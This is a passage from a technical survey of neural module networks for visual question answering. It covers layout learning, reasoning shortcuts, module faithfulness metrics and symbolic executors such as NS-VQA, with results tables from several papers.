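When trained only on answers, N2NMN is about as accurate as a network without programs. Both score close to chance on questions that compare two objects, which require finding each object separately.

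The search after imitation raised accuracy on every type of question, but the layouts did not necessarily become more legible. In one example, the policy added a `filter` step that removed empty background from a heatmap before the final comparison. This corrected the answer by making up for a fault in an earlier module, although nothing in the question corresponded to the added step.

### Does the question leak past the layout?

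Vedantam and colleagues object that N2NMN's word mixtures let the question bypass the program. If the program is only the layout, some such bypass is unavoidable because the layout contains no content words, so the condition p(a | i, x, z) = p(a | i, z) fails by design. If the word mixtures are counted as part of *z*, the condition holds, but a person could follow the program only if each module received the words for its own step.

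Hu and colleagues show a CLEVR example in which this is not so. A `find` module that should locate a red metallic thing also gives weight to the word "right", which belongs to the next step. They suggest that the module uses the word to concentrate on the left half of the image, because the next step searches to the right of the thing found. If so, the module's heatmap does not show all the red metallic things.

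The example proves that words can leak between steps, but not that this leakage explains the 96.19% accuracy on SHAPES. One could test this by removing other steps' words from each module's mixture and measuring how much accuracy falls. The closest available evidence comes from a simpler dataset, where it is clear which word each module needs.

### Thousands of images for each question

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018), published the year before CLOSURE, introduced SQOOP to test whether networks can reason about new pairs of familiar objects. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one symbol is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. Both symbols in the question always appear in the image. When the answer is "no", the image also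 contains decoys. For "Is there an A left of a B?", some other symbol is left of a B, and an A is left of something else.

In the hardest version, each first symbol has only one partner during training, which gives 144 questions for training and leaves 4,896 for testing. The training set has a million examples, or almost 7,000 images per training question, which is more than enough to eliminate any program that is right by coincidence. But a network can learn to treat each first symbol and its partner as a unit, and the training answers don't penalize this.

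Bahdanau and colleagues connected three modules, one for each symbol and one for the relation, in two ways. In the tree layout, the two symbol modules process the image separately and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the module for the first symbol passes its output to the module for the second, which passes its output to the relation module.

The tree answered nearly all the test questions correctly, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than chance in that version and still failed badly when each symbol had 18 partners, although it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. Five chain networks trained on the hardest version gave test answers that hardly agreed (a kappa of 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so the training answers evidently did not determine how a chain should treat new pairs. Two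 networks without programs, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%.

### Learning the layout from answers

Bahdanau and colleagues then let the network choose between the tree and the chain. With only two candidates, it can run both and add up their predictions, so it doesn't need REINFORCE:

p(a) = p(tree) p(a | tree) + p(chain) p(a | chain)

They varied the tree's initial probability and tested two module designs, the residual design of Johnson and colleagues and an adapted version of N2NMN's `find`. The table shows the test error in per cent and the tree's probability at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

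| Modules | Initial p(tree) | Error, 1 partner | Final p(tree), 1 partner | Error, 18 partners | Final p(tree), 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.9 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.5 | 0.00 | 5.1 | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

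In the hardest version, networks that began with a low probability of the tree never moved towards it, and they answered a third to a half of the test questions wrongly. The formula suggests why. The derivative of log p(a) with respect to p(tree) is

[p(a | tree) − p(a | chain)] / p(a)

Once both layouts answer the training questions correctly, this is zero, so training favors neither layout. The chain's failure on new pairs has no effect because those pairs never occur in training.

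Bahdanau and colleagues point out that the number of possible layouts grows exponentially on harder datasets, so a network would be very unlikely to start with a 0.1 probability of sampling the right one.

The residual modules that started at 0.5 reached 1.6% error without converging on one layout. When Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts separately, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The mixture works because the tree has slightly more than half the weight. If the tree gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the mixture gives it at least 0.56 × 0.99 = 0.55, whatever the chain predicts. Someone who saw only the answers would think the network had learned the right structure, although it gives 44% of the probability to the chain, which fails on new questions.

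### Blurred instructions

In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree and let each module learn its own word weights, as in N2NMN. In the hardest version, the error averaged 27.2% and varied greatly between runs. With two partners for each symbol, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and one had an error of 26%. With 18 partners, all ten runs succeeded.

In the hardest version, most networks that handled new pairs well had one module that concentrated on the first symbol and another that concentrated on the second. With two partners, many networks did well with weights that were much more spread out. Even in typical successful runs, the two modules that find the symbols also gave weight to the relation word, as N2NMN's `find` module did with "right".

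These results support part of the objection by Vedantam and colleagues. Modules trained on answers take in words meant for other steps, and high accuracy on new questions doesn't rule this out. But the objection goes too far if it implies that such a network must lose its compositional structure, because the modules still worked in new combinations when the training questions were varied enough.

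### Soft choices instead of sampled layouts

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) removed the discrete choice of layout. At each step, its model, Stack-NMN, gives every module a weight, runs them all and takes a weighted average of the results. Backpropagation can therefore adjust the choice of modules directly.

The modules store their heatmaps on a stack, where the last heatmap added is the first to be removed. For the cylinder question, `Find` would add a heatmap of the cylinders and then one of the cubes. `Transform` would replace the top heatmap with one of the area left of the cubes, `And` would replace both heatmaps with their overlap, and `Answer` would turn the result into "yes" or "no". In practice, the stack after each step is a weighted average of the stacks that the different modules would produce.

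With layout supervision, Stack-NMN answered 96.5% of CLEVR questions correctly. Without it, accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 69.0% for N2NMN. By the end of training, one module typically had more than 98% of the weight, even without layout supervision. The small remaining weights still influenced some answers, because accuracy fell to 94.8% with layout supervision and 90.0% without it when Hu and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted module at each step during testing.

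Soft weights make the layout much easier to learn, but the bypass remains. Stack-NMN's modules, including `Answer`, receive a mixture of outputs from an LSTM that reads the question in both directions, so the vector at the word "cube" can also contain information about the rest of the question. A display of the most heavily weighted words may therefore omit some of what a module receives.

### Can people follow the steps?

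Hu and colleagues tested whether people understand Stack-NMN better than MAC, which also works in steps but has no separate modules. For each step, participants saw the heatmaps and the highlighted words. In one test, they also saw the final answer and rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they predicted whether the answer was correct without seeing it. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

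| System | Clarity | Success at predicting failure (95% interval) | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, layout supervision | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. MAC always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN took on average, which may explain part of the difference.

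The evidence from the prediction test is weaker. Participants did reliably better than chance only for the Stack-NMN trained without layouts, and its interval overlaps those of the other two systems. Intervals this wide correspond to about 200 predictions per system, which is too few to establish a difference of six or eight points.

The version with the highest clarity rating also had the lowest score for predicting failure. Hu and colleagues suspect that layout supervision taught it to produce intuitive layouts that don't reflect how it finds the answer. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is a reason not to treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

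### Reasoning shortcuts

Related research examines whether a network's intermediate outputs have the intended meanings when the program is already correct. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) covers systems in which a neural network detects concepts in an image and fixed logical rules turn them into an answer. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network fits the answers as well as possible but its concepts have the wrong meaning. For example, a car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians, so a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop correctly. If the same network is reused in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

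Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the fixed rule. The network has learned a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every *g* in the training data

although α(g) differs from *g* for at least some of them. One can count the shortcuts by listing all the possible maps α and checking which ones satisfy this condition.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two bits, where the answer is whether the bits differ. The pairs 00 and 11 have the same answer, so a network given one can report the other and still answer correctly. The same is true of 01 and 10. Each of the four pairs can therefore be reported in two ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps that always lead to the correct answer. Only one of them reports every pair correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. Collecting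 more training data would not help, because the data already contain every possible pair.

If the count of shortcuts is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts. This theorem assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that hedging between concepts that lead to different answers can't improve the network's fit. But if the network can learn any map and the data include every combination of concepts, the count is zero only when each combination has its own answer, which is impossible for a yes/no question about a scene with several objects.

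Restricting the network makes the condition easier to meet. If the same network reads each bit separately, it can only get both right or flip both, so one shortcut remains. If the answer is instead the sum of the bits, flipping them turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which removes the last shortcut. In general, if a network reads *k* inputs in the same way, each value must give a different answer when all *k* inputs have that value. The error in the concepts is then at most on the order of the *k*-th root of the error in the answers. With two inputs, a network that gets 1% of answers wrong could still get roughly 10% of concepts wrong.

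### Which extra supervision helps

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies in 2023. The table gives their results for DeepProbLog, a system that applies logical rules to the probabilities of the detected concepts. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concepts present that the network finds.

| Remedy | Task | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
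|---|---|---|---|
| Read each input separately | whether three bits have an odd sum | shortcuts in 100% of runs | 0% |
| Train on a second task | sum and product of two digits | concept F1 of 0.0 (sum only) or 37.6 (product only) | 99.8 |
| Reconstruct the image | sum of two digits, with 16 of 100 pairs in training | concept F1 of 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Label some concepts | the same digit sums | 0.1 | 0.1 |
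| Label some concepts and encourage varied predictions | the same digit sums | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Label the concepts | driving scenes | concept F1 of 39.4 | 60.5 |

Reconstruction probably failed because it only requires different concepts to have different codes, so a network can still swap the digits' meanings. Prob-NMN had the same problem when trained without its prior. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) likewise reports that reconstruction and penalties for uneven predictions fail on harder tasks. It proposes building the network around prototypes of the concepts, which requires fewer labels.

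Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive and can make the answers worse. In the driving experiment, it lowered the answer F1 score from 71.4 to 68.2.

The success of a second task is encouraging for VQA, where thousands of different programs use the same modules. A `filter[cube]` module that also returned cylinders might still lead to the right answer to one question, but it would give wrong answers to another about the number of cubes. This argument holds only if the programs are correct. If the generator is also learning, it can change the programs to suit the faulty modules.

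Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, analyse a similar case, where a network learns both the concepts and the rule that turns them into an answer. In one example, the network must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data include no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The network can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, then subtract the second from the first. This is correct for every training pair but wrong for every missing pair. Bortolotti and colleagues find that remedies that work when the rule is fixed often fail when the network must also learn it.

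Their definition does not count a consistent renaming as a shortcut, because people can match the learned concepts to the right names afterwards. By this standard, swapping `relate[left]` and `relate[right]` throughout the system would be harmless, but it would still mislead anyone who read the programs without knowing about the swap.

Checking in advance whether a task allows shortcuts is hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete, so an efficient method for all tasks is unlikely to exist. Checking only whether pairs of concepts can swap meanings can miss shortcuts, because three or more concepts can exchange meanings in a cycle even when no two can swap.

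*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends dividing the probability equally among interpretations that the data can't distinguish. Many current systems instead commit to one interpretation without evidence for it. The SQOOP network that gave the tree a probability of 0.56 came close to an equal split, and its uncertainty would have been a useful warning to anyone who checked the layout probabilities as well as the answers.

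## Whether learned modules do what their names say

Researchers first tested whether modules do the jobs they are named for by looking at pictures of what the modules respond to, and later by scoring the modules' outputs.

### Swapping one module for another

To see which parts of an image affect the answer, Johnson and colleagues summed the scores of all possible answers, computed the gradient of this sum with respect to the last module's output, and displayed the gradient's size at each position. In their examples, the bright areas cover the right objects, even for questions with several conditions. When they swapped one module for another, such as purple for blue, left for right or "and" for "or", both the bright areas and the answer changed sharply. They took this as proof that each module performs its intended function.

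The swaps show that the exchanged module affects the final result in roughly the right way, but not what the module itself returned. In the cylinder question, for example, `filter[cube]` could leave all the objects in the grid and mark the cubes, and `relate[left]` could learn to read the mark. Replacing `filter[cube]` with `filter[sphere]` would still change the final picture correctly, even though neither module had filtered anything.

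Gradients are also a poor way to inspect earlier steps, as Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) found in *Transparency by Design*. They made a gradient map for a step that should locate a brown cylinder, then replaced a later module that reports colour with one that reports size. The map for the earlier step changed, although a module's output can't depend on what comes after it. A gradient passes backwards from the answer through all the later modules, so the map mixes their behaviour with that of the earlier step.

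### Masks that people can inspect

Mascharka and colleagues redesigned the modules so that the filtering, relation and logic steps pass on only an attention mask, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each position in the image. In Johnson and colleagues' system, one module passes 14 × 14 × 128 = 25,088 numbers to the next, whereas a mask of the same resolution has 196. The `and` module takes the smaller of its two inputs at each position and `or` takes the larger, so neither has learned parameters. A filter module multiplies the image features by the mask it receives and computes a new mask from the result.

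A person who views a mask sees everything that one step passes to the next. Only the modules near the end, which are used to find a colour or a count, return grids that people can't easily read. The network answered 98.7% of CLEVR questions correctly when first trained, and 99.1% after two improvements based on what the masks showed.

Mascharka and colleagues scored the masks by generating 1,000 new images with 10,000 questions and checking whether the centre of each region that a filter module attended to fell on a correct object. Precision, the share of attended regions that were correct, was only 0.41, while recall, the share of correct objects attended to, was 0.86. The main fault was faint attention on the empty background, which later modules could ignore, so training never removed it. A small penalty on attention raised precision to 0.90 and recall to 0.92, and a finer grid raised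 them to 0.98 and 0.99.

This is strong evidence that the filter modules find the right objects in ordinary CLEVR images, but the test covers no other type of module and provides little evidence about unfamiliar images. When Mascharka and colleagues trained the network on CLEVR-CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders each come in only four colours, the cube module missed a cyan cube and gave some attention to a brown cylinder. The network identified shapes with a probability of 0.90 in familiar colours and 0.22 in new ones. For colours, the figures were 0.91 and 0.84. The module had learned something closer to "cube in one of the usual colours", and tests on the training combinations could not have revealed this.

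### Reading the steps of a generic module network

The generic modules of Johnson and colleagues don't produce masks, but in *CLEVR-Ref+*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a way to get masks from their outputs. They trained the modules on a different task, marking the objects that a phrase describes, such as "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". A final module, `Segment`, converts the last grid into a mask. Because all the grids are the same size, Liu and colleagues could attach the trained `Segment` module to any earlier step and compare the resulting mask with the correct one from CLEVR's object lists.

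The measure of the match was intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. IoU stayed high after every module except `unique`, which should just pass on the one object it receives. It dropped by 0.66 on average after `unique` and recovered after the next module. In the examples, the output of `unique` most often appeared to cover everything except the right object.

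A likely reason is that `unique` never comes directly before `Segment`. Only modules for spatial relations or shared properties can follow it, so it can pass them the object in any form they learn to use. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the network uses `unique` to prepare the input for these modules.

Liu and colleagues describe their results as the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. Their task made this easier to show than VQA would, because a mask gives far more information about a module's mistakes than a one-word answer. They acknowledge that the method doesn't transfer directly to VQA, because the last modules in VQA discard the positions that `Segment` needs.

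### How one module absorbs another's work

Subramanian and colleagues tested modules on NLVR2, a dataset that pairs photographs with statements. Their system builds on LXMERT, a network that processes the statement and the image together. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each image, and modules such as `find` and `filter` return a probability for each box.

The `filter` module multiplies the probability it receives by its own score. Suppose the program `filter[black](find[dogs])` is applied to a box containing a white dog. `find` should return 0.9 because the box contains a dog, and `filter` should contribute 0.1 because the dog isn't black, which gives a product of 0.09. But the product is the same if `find` returns 0.1 and `filter` contributes 0.9. When only the final count affects the answer, both pairs of scores give the same training loss.

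The vector for each word can carry information about the rest of the sentence, as in Stack-NMN. `find[dogs]` can therefore learn to look for black dogs when "black" occurs elsewhere in the sentence, and for all dogs otherwise. If the vector carried only the word's own meaning, sentences about all dogs would correct this, since `find[dogs]` must return white dogs for them too. Using the same module in many programs therefore doesn't force it to do only its own job when the vectors carry this extra information.

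### Three ways to count

The counting module can also do work meant for the modules below it. Every program in this system counts something, because even `exist` checks whether a count is at least one. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs. Let p_b be the probability of box *b* and v_b a vector describing its contents.

**Layer-count** is the most flexible. It adds up the box vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the result through small neural networks:

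count = FF₁(LayerNorm(FF₂(Σ_b p_b v_b)))

**Sum-count** adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn:

count = Σ_b p_b

**Graph-count**, a design from earlier work on counting, also ignores the box contents. It has fewer than 300 learned parameters, which it uses to discount overlapping boxes and boxes with low probabilities.

If Sum-count returns the wrong number, training can correct it only by changing the probabilities it receives, which means adjusting `find` and `filter`. With Layer-count, training can change the counter's own weights instead. Layer-count also receives information about what the boxes contain, so it can learn to recognise the objects itself, and training may then do little to improve the earlier modules. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although `find` had returned meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes.

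Sum-count has its own problems. It counts two boxes around the same dog as two dogs, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count is a compromise that avoids these mistakes without using the image.

### Scoring the modules against boxes drawn by people

Experts annotated 536 examples by drawing the boxes that each `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` step should return. Subramanian and colleagues gave the system the correct program and the words that belonged to each module, so the scores measure only how well it executes programs.

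A proposed box counts as aligned with an expert's box if their IoU is above 0.5, and a module selects a proposed box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that align with an expert's box. Recall is the share of the experts' boxes that align with at least one selected box. Their harmonic mean is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an image shows two dogs, A and B, and the detector proposes five boxes for `find[dogs]`.

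| Proposed box | IoU with the expert's box | Probability from `find` | Selected? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (dog A) | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 (dog A) | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 (dog B) | 0.1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.4 (dog B) | 0.6 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0 (a bench) | 0 | no | no |

Two of the three selected boxes are aligned, so precision is 2/3. Only dog A has a box that is both selected and aligned, so recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. Yet the probabilities add up to 2, so even Sum-count would return the correct number of dogs.

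The reported scores are averages over examples. The average F1 can be much lower than the average precision and recall, because an example's F1 is high only when its precision and recall are both high. If one example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 and another has the reverse, average precision and average recall are both 0.55, but the average F1 is 0.18.

### What the remedies achieved

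The comparison below gives each model's answer accuracy in per cent and its faithfulness as an F1 score from 0 to 1. The highest possible F1 is below 1 because the detector doesn't always propose a suitable box.

| Model | Answer accuracy | All modules | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT without modules | 71.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
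| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, separate words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The model with Layer-count is nearly as accurate as LXMERT, but its faithfulness is only 0.11. Even when its program is correct, a reader who trusted the steps would usually be misled. A restricted counter raises faithfulness to 0.28 without extra annotation, but lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

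The "separate words" remedy gives each module only its own words from the sentence. For `find[dogs]`, the system blanks out every word except "dogs" before LXMERT processes the sentence, so the vector for "dogs" can't include information from other words, such as "black". In one example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas when given the full sentence, presumably because the other words restricted it to llamas that were eating, but it found them when given only its own word. The remedy lowers accuracy by 2.3 points and requires information about which words belong to which module. Here that information came from crowdworkers who had broken the sentences into steps for an earlier dataset.

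Pretraining gives `find` and `filter` direct supervision before the system is trained on NLVR2. Subramanian and colleagues used GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?" to train the modules to give high probabilities to boxes that closely matched the right objects and low probabilities to the others. This requires no new annotation for NLVR2 and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it depends on another dataset in which people have already marked the objects.

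With both remedies, faithfulness reached 0.47, still far from the ceiling of 0.89, and accuracy was 68.7%, 2.5 points below the Layer-count model. Rare objects accounted for some of the shortfall in faithfulness. The best model's average score was 0.71 for "dogs" but 0.22 for "roll of toilet paper" and 0.05 for "safety pin". The `relocate` module, which mostly had to find small things such as tongues, did worse than in the original model.

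These numbers also depend on how one averages them. Subramanian and colleagues report three alternatives.

| Scoring method | Layer-count | Graph-count, both remedies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, forgiving near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

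The forgiving method lowers precision only for selected boxes that don't touch a correct box. In the dog example, it would ignore the poor fit of box 4 and raise precision to 1. The model with both remedies scores higher than the Layer-count model under every method. Depending on the method, its faithfulness score may be more than four times as high or only 1.4 times as high, so a score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

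### Does faithfulness help with new programs?

A module that performs exactly the operation it is named for should work in new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training visual models on programs of up to seven modules and testing them on longer ones. A second test used programs with more `filter` steps than any in training, and a third used programs that combined `filter` and `with-relation` for the first time. The more faithful models did not generalise better, and the Layer-count model tended to do best.

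A text model gave the opposite result. Subramanian and colleagues also built a module network for DROP, whose questions about written passages often require comparing numbers or dates. They trained it on questions that ask for a maximum or use "greater than" and tested it on questions that ask for a minimum or use "less than", supplying the correct programs in both cases. When they also trained the number and date modules to pick out the right values, answer F1 on the new questions rose from 32.3 to 78.3.

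Neither experiment isolates the effect of faithfulness. The visual models differ in their counters, and a more capable counter may generalise better even if the modules below it are unfaithful. Layer-count can process the image again when an unfamiliar combination produces poor probabilities. In the text experiment, the extra supervision made the modules more faithful but also gave them information the other model did not receive. One plausible reason for the large gain is that finding the smallest number uses the same list of numbers as finding the largest, so a model that has learned to extract the list correctly can reuse it.

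The text model also has an optional module, `extract-answer`, that predicts the answer directly from the passage. Including such a module can make the others less faithful. Removing it improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 on a scale where lower is better, but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. When a question's program consists of `extract-answer` alone, the other modules learn nothing from that question.

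The stronger reason to want faithful modules is therefore that people can use their outputs, since the modules can't be relied on to generalise better. If the system miscounts black dogs, a faithful `find` lets someone see whether it missed a dog or mistook its colour. Someone inspecting the Layer-count model in the same way could blame a module whose output barely affected the count. Berlot-Attwell points out that restricting modules to keep them faithful leaves them less room to learn new operations, and supervising them requires more annotation.

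### How specialised modules should be

Dividing a network into parts does not by itself make the parts specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could have recognised its own digit and sent the other half only whether it was odd or even. By two of their three measures, this specialisation appeared only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves were present. The third measure began to rise when more connections were present, but did not rise substantially until the share fell to about 11%.

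Narrow connections between modules may thus help explain why Mascharka and colleagues' masks were so accurate, but they are not enough to ensure that modules do what their names say. Subramanian and colleagues' modules pass each other only 36 probabilities per image, yet `find` could still do the work of `filter` because it received the rest of the sentence through another route.

Where one draws the boundaries also matters. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) analyses a simple task with eight objects, each with a unique position number and one of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. A network can learn the correct outputs from the three properties or memorise them for each position, and both solutions give the same training answers. Memorising requires all eight objects, while learning from the properties needs only three suitable ones, and four chosen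 at random are enough 91% of the time.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that linear networks without modules always learn a mixture of the two solutions. Modular networks can learn the general rule fully, but only if their modules perfectly separate the properties from the position numbers. An experiment with a nonlinear network that read numbers from 0 to 999 agreed with the theory. This suggests that a VQA designer has to know how the task divides before the modules can be useful.

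Giving each operation its own image encoder isn't always best. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* compared networks that use one image encoder for all operations, one per group of related operations, or one per operation. The networks with grouped encoders generalised best on questions about digits with new combinations of colour, size and brightness, and ten times as much training data did not improve the results. On CLEVR-CoGenT, grouped encoders raised accuracy on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0% to 94.4%.

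The groups of operations may not even need to make sense to people. Yamada and colleagues tested several ways of assigning CLEVR's 26 operations to Transformer modules, and always supplied the correct programs.

| Assignment | Modules | Accuracy on CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per module | 26 | 90.9 |
| Operations with similar meanings share a module | 12 | 93.7 |
| Randomly chosen operations share a module | 12 | 93.0 |
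| The module depends on the step's position in the program | 12 | 68.4 |

The network evidently needs to use the same module whenever an operation appears, but random groups work almost as well as meaningful ones. Good accuracy on new combinations is therefore weak evidence that the modules correspond to concepts people would recognise.

An alternative is to let modules specialise without naming them in advance, then work out what each one does. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes modules compete during training so that each handles a particular group of classes. Its experiments are deliberately small, and the paper cautions that they don't establish modular computation throughout a network.

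### Checking individual steps in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems no longer train a set of modules together. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes how they instead use programs that call existing vision models. These models can still make mistakes, but one can't take over another's work during training if they aren't trained together.

Researchers now also evaluate the intermediate steps of vision-language models, which may write out their reasoning or edit the image while working towards an answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) argues that scoring only the answer is inadequate for these models, as it is for module networks, because a model can answer correctly after misdescribing the image or incorrectly after describing it accurately.

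*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge the visual evidence that a model produces while reasoning toward an answer. The evidence is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o can answer correctly from that evidence alone. Experts therefore don't have to draw boxes for every step, but the scores depend on how well GPT-4o interprets images. Evidence can also pass both tests without having influenced the answer.

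*See2Think* (2026) comes closer to checking that influence. Its benchmark covers models that request visual operations and receive a new image after each one. It scores whether the operation was relevant, whether the new image shows what the model requested, and whether the later reasoning uses information from that image. The second score resembles module-wise faithfulness. Subramanian and colleagues' F1 does not measure the third, since `find` would get a perfect score for the right boxes even if Layer-count did not use them. In a module network, one could test directly whether the count depends on those boxes by changing the boxes `find` outputs and checking whether the count changes accordingly.

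## Running the program with fixed symbolic operations

A module can stop doing what its name describes only if training shapes its behavior. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, ruled this out by writing every operation by hand. In their system, NS-VQA, neural networks process the image and the question, and ordinary Python code computes the answer.

### A table of objects

The scene parser turns the image into a table with one row per object. A detector, Mask R-CNN, outlines each object and labels its colour, material, shape and size. A second network estimates the object's 3D coordinates from the outlined object and the whole image. The program generator is a pair of LSTMs, like that of Johnson and colleagues, but its decoder also receives a weighted mixture of the question's words at each step. The executor has one short Python function for each of CLEVR's 40 program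 symbols and no learned parameters.

In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, the question asks what a grey ball is made of, and identifies the ball as being the same size as the cylinder. The scene parser produces this table (without the coordinates, which the program doesn't need):

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | grey |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | grey |
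| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | grey |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The program then runs from top to bottom:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| `scene` | objects 1 to 6 |
| `filter[cylinder]` | 3 |
| `unique` | 3, as a single object |
| `same_size` | 1, 4 |
| `filter[grey]` | 1 |
| `filter[sphere]` | 1 |
| `unique` | 1, as a single object |
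| `query_material` | rubber |

Each operation is guaranteed to apply its named function correctly to the table. `same_size` returns exactly the other objects with the same entry in the size column, regardless of the rest of the question. But nothing guarantees that the table matches the image or that the program matches the question. If the scene parser labels object 1 as metal, every step runs correctly but the program returns the wrong answer, "metal". If the generator writes `filter[red]` instead of `filter[grey]`, the program finds object 4 and returns the same wrong answer.

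A third kind of error is less obvious. Suppose the scene parser labels the cylinder as small. `same_size` then returns objects 2, 5 and 6, none of which is a grey sphere, so the last `unique` has nothing to return. When a step can't use the previous step's output, NS-VQA picks at random from the answers the final operation could give. Here it would pick the correct answer, "rubber", half the time, and the program would only have narrowed the choice to two materials.

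*WINE* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measured both kinds of dependence by running NS-VQA's executor on 1,024 CLEVR questions, with the spatial relations supplied. The executor answered every question correctly when given the true attributes and the correct programs. Accuracy was 91.7% with attributes from a small vision-language model, and altering a step in 20% of the programs as well lowered it to 78.3%. This drop implies that roughly a quarter of the altered programs still led to the right answer.

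### Hundreds of annotations instead of thousands

Yi and colleagues train the generator on a few annotated programs and then fine-tune it with REINFORCE on questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of CLEVR questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Annotated programs | All questions | Counting | Comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.4 | 64.5 | 53.7 |
| 180 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
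| 270 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

With 270 annotations, the choice of programs hardly matters (the standard deviation is below 0.1 points), but results vary more with fewer.

NS-VQA also produces more accurate programs, recovering 88% of the reference programs with 500 annotations. Yi and colleagues found that the model of Johnson and colleagues recovers only about half with 9,000 annotations, and that it tends to produce long, wrong programs that give the right answer. Johnson and colleagues reported 88.6% answer accuracy with that many annotations. If the two measurements describe similar models, Johnson and colleagues' model answered at least about 38% of all questions correctly using programs that didn't match the reference.

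That comparison may be too harsh on the older model. Vedantam and colleagues' baseline follows the same three training steps and reached 63% program accuracy with only 1,000 annotations, so the result evidently depends on implementation details. Prob-NMN, which also learns its modules, reached 94% with the same 1,000 pairs. A model can therefore learn to produce accurate programs from few annotations without a fixed executor.

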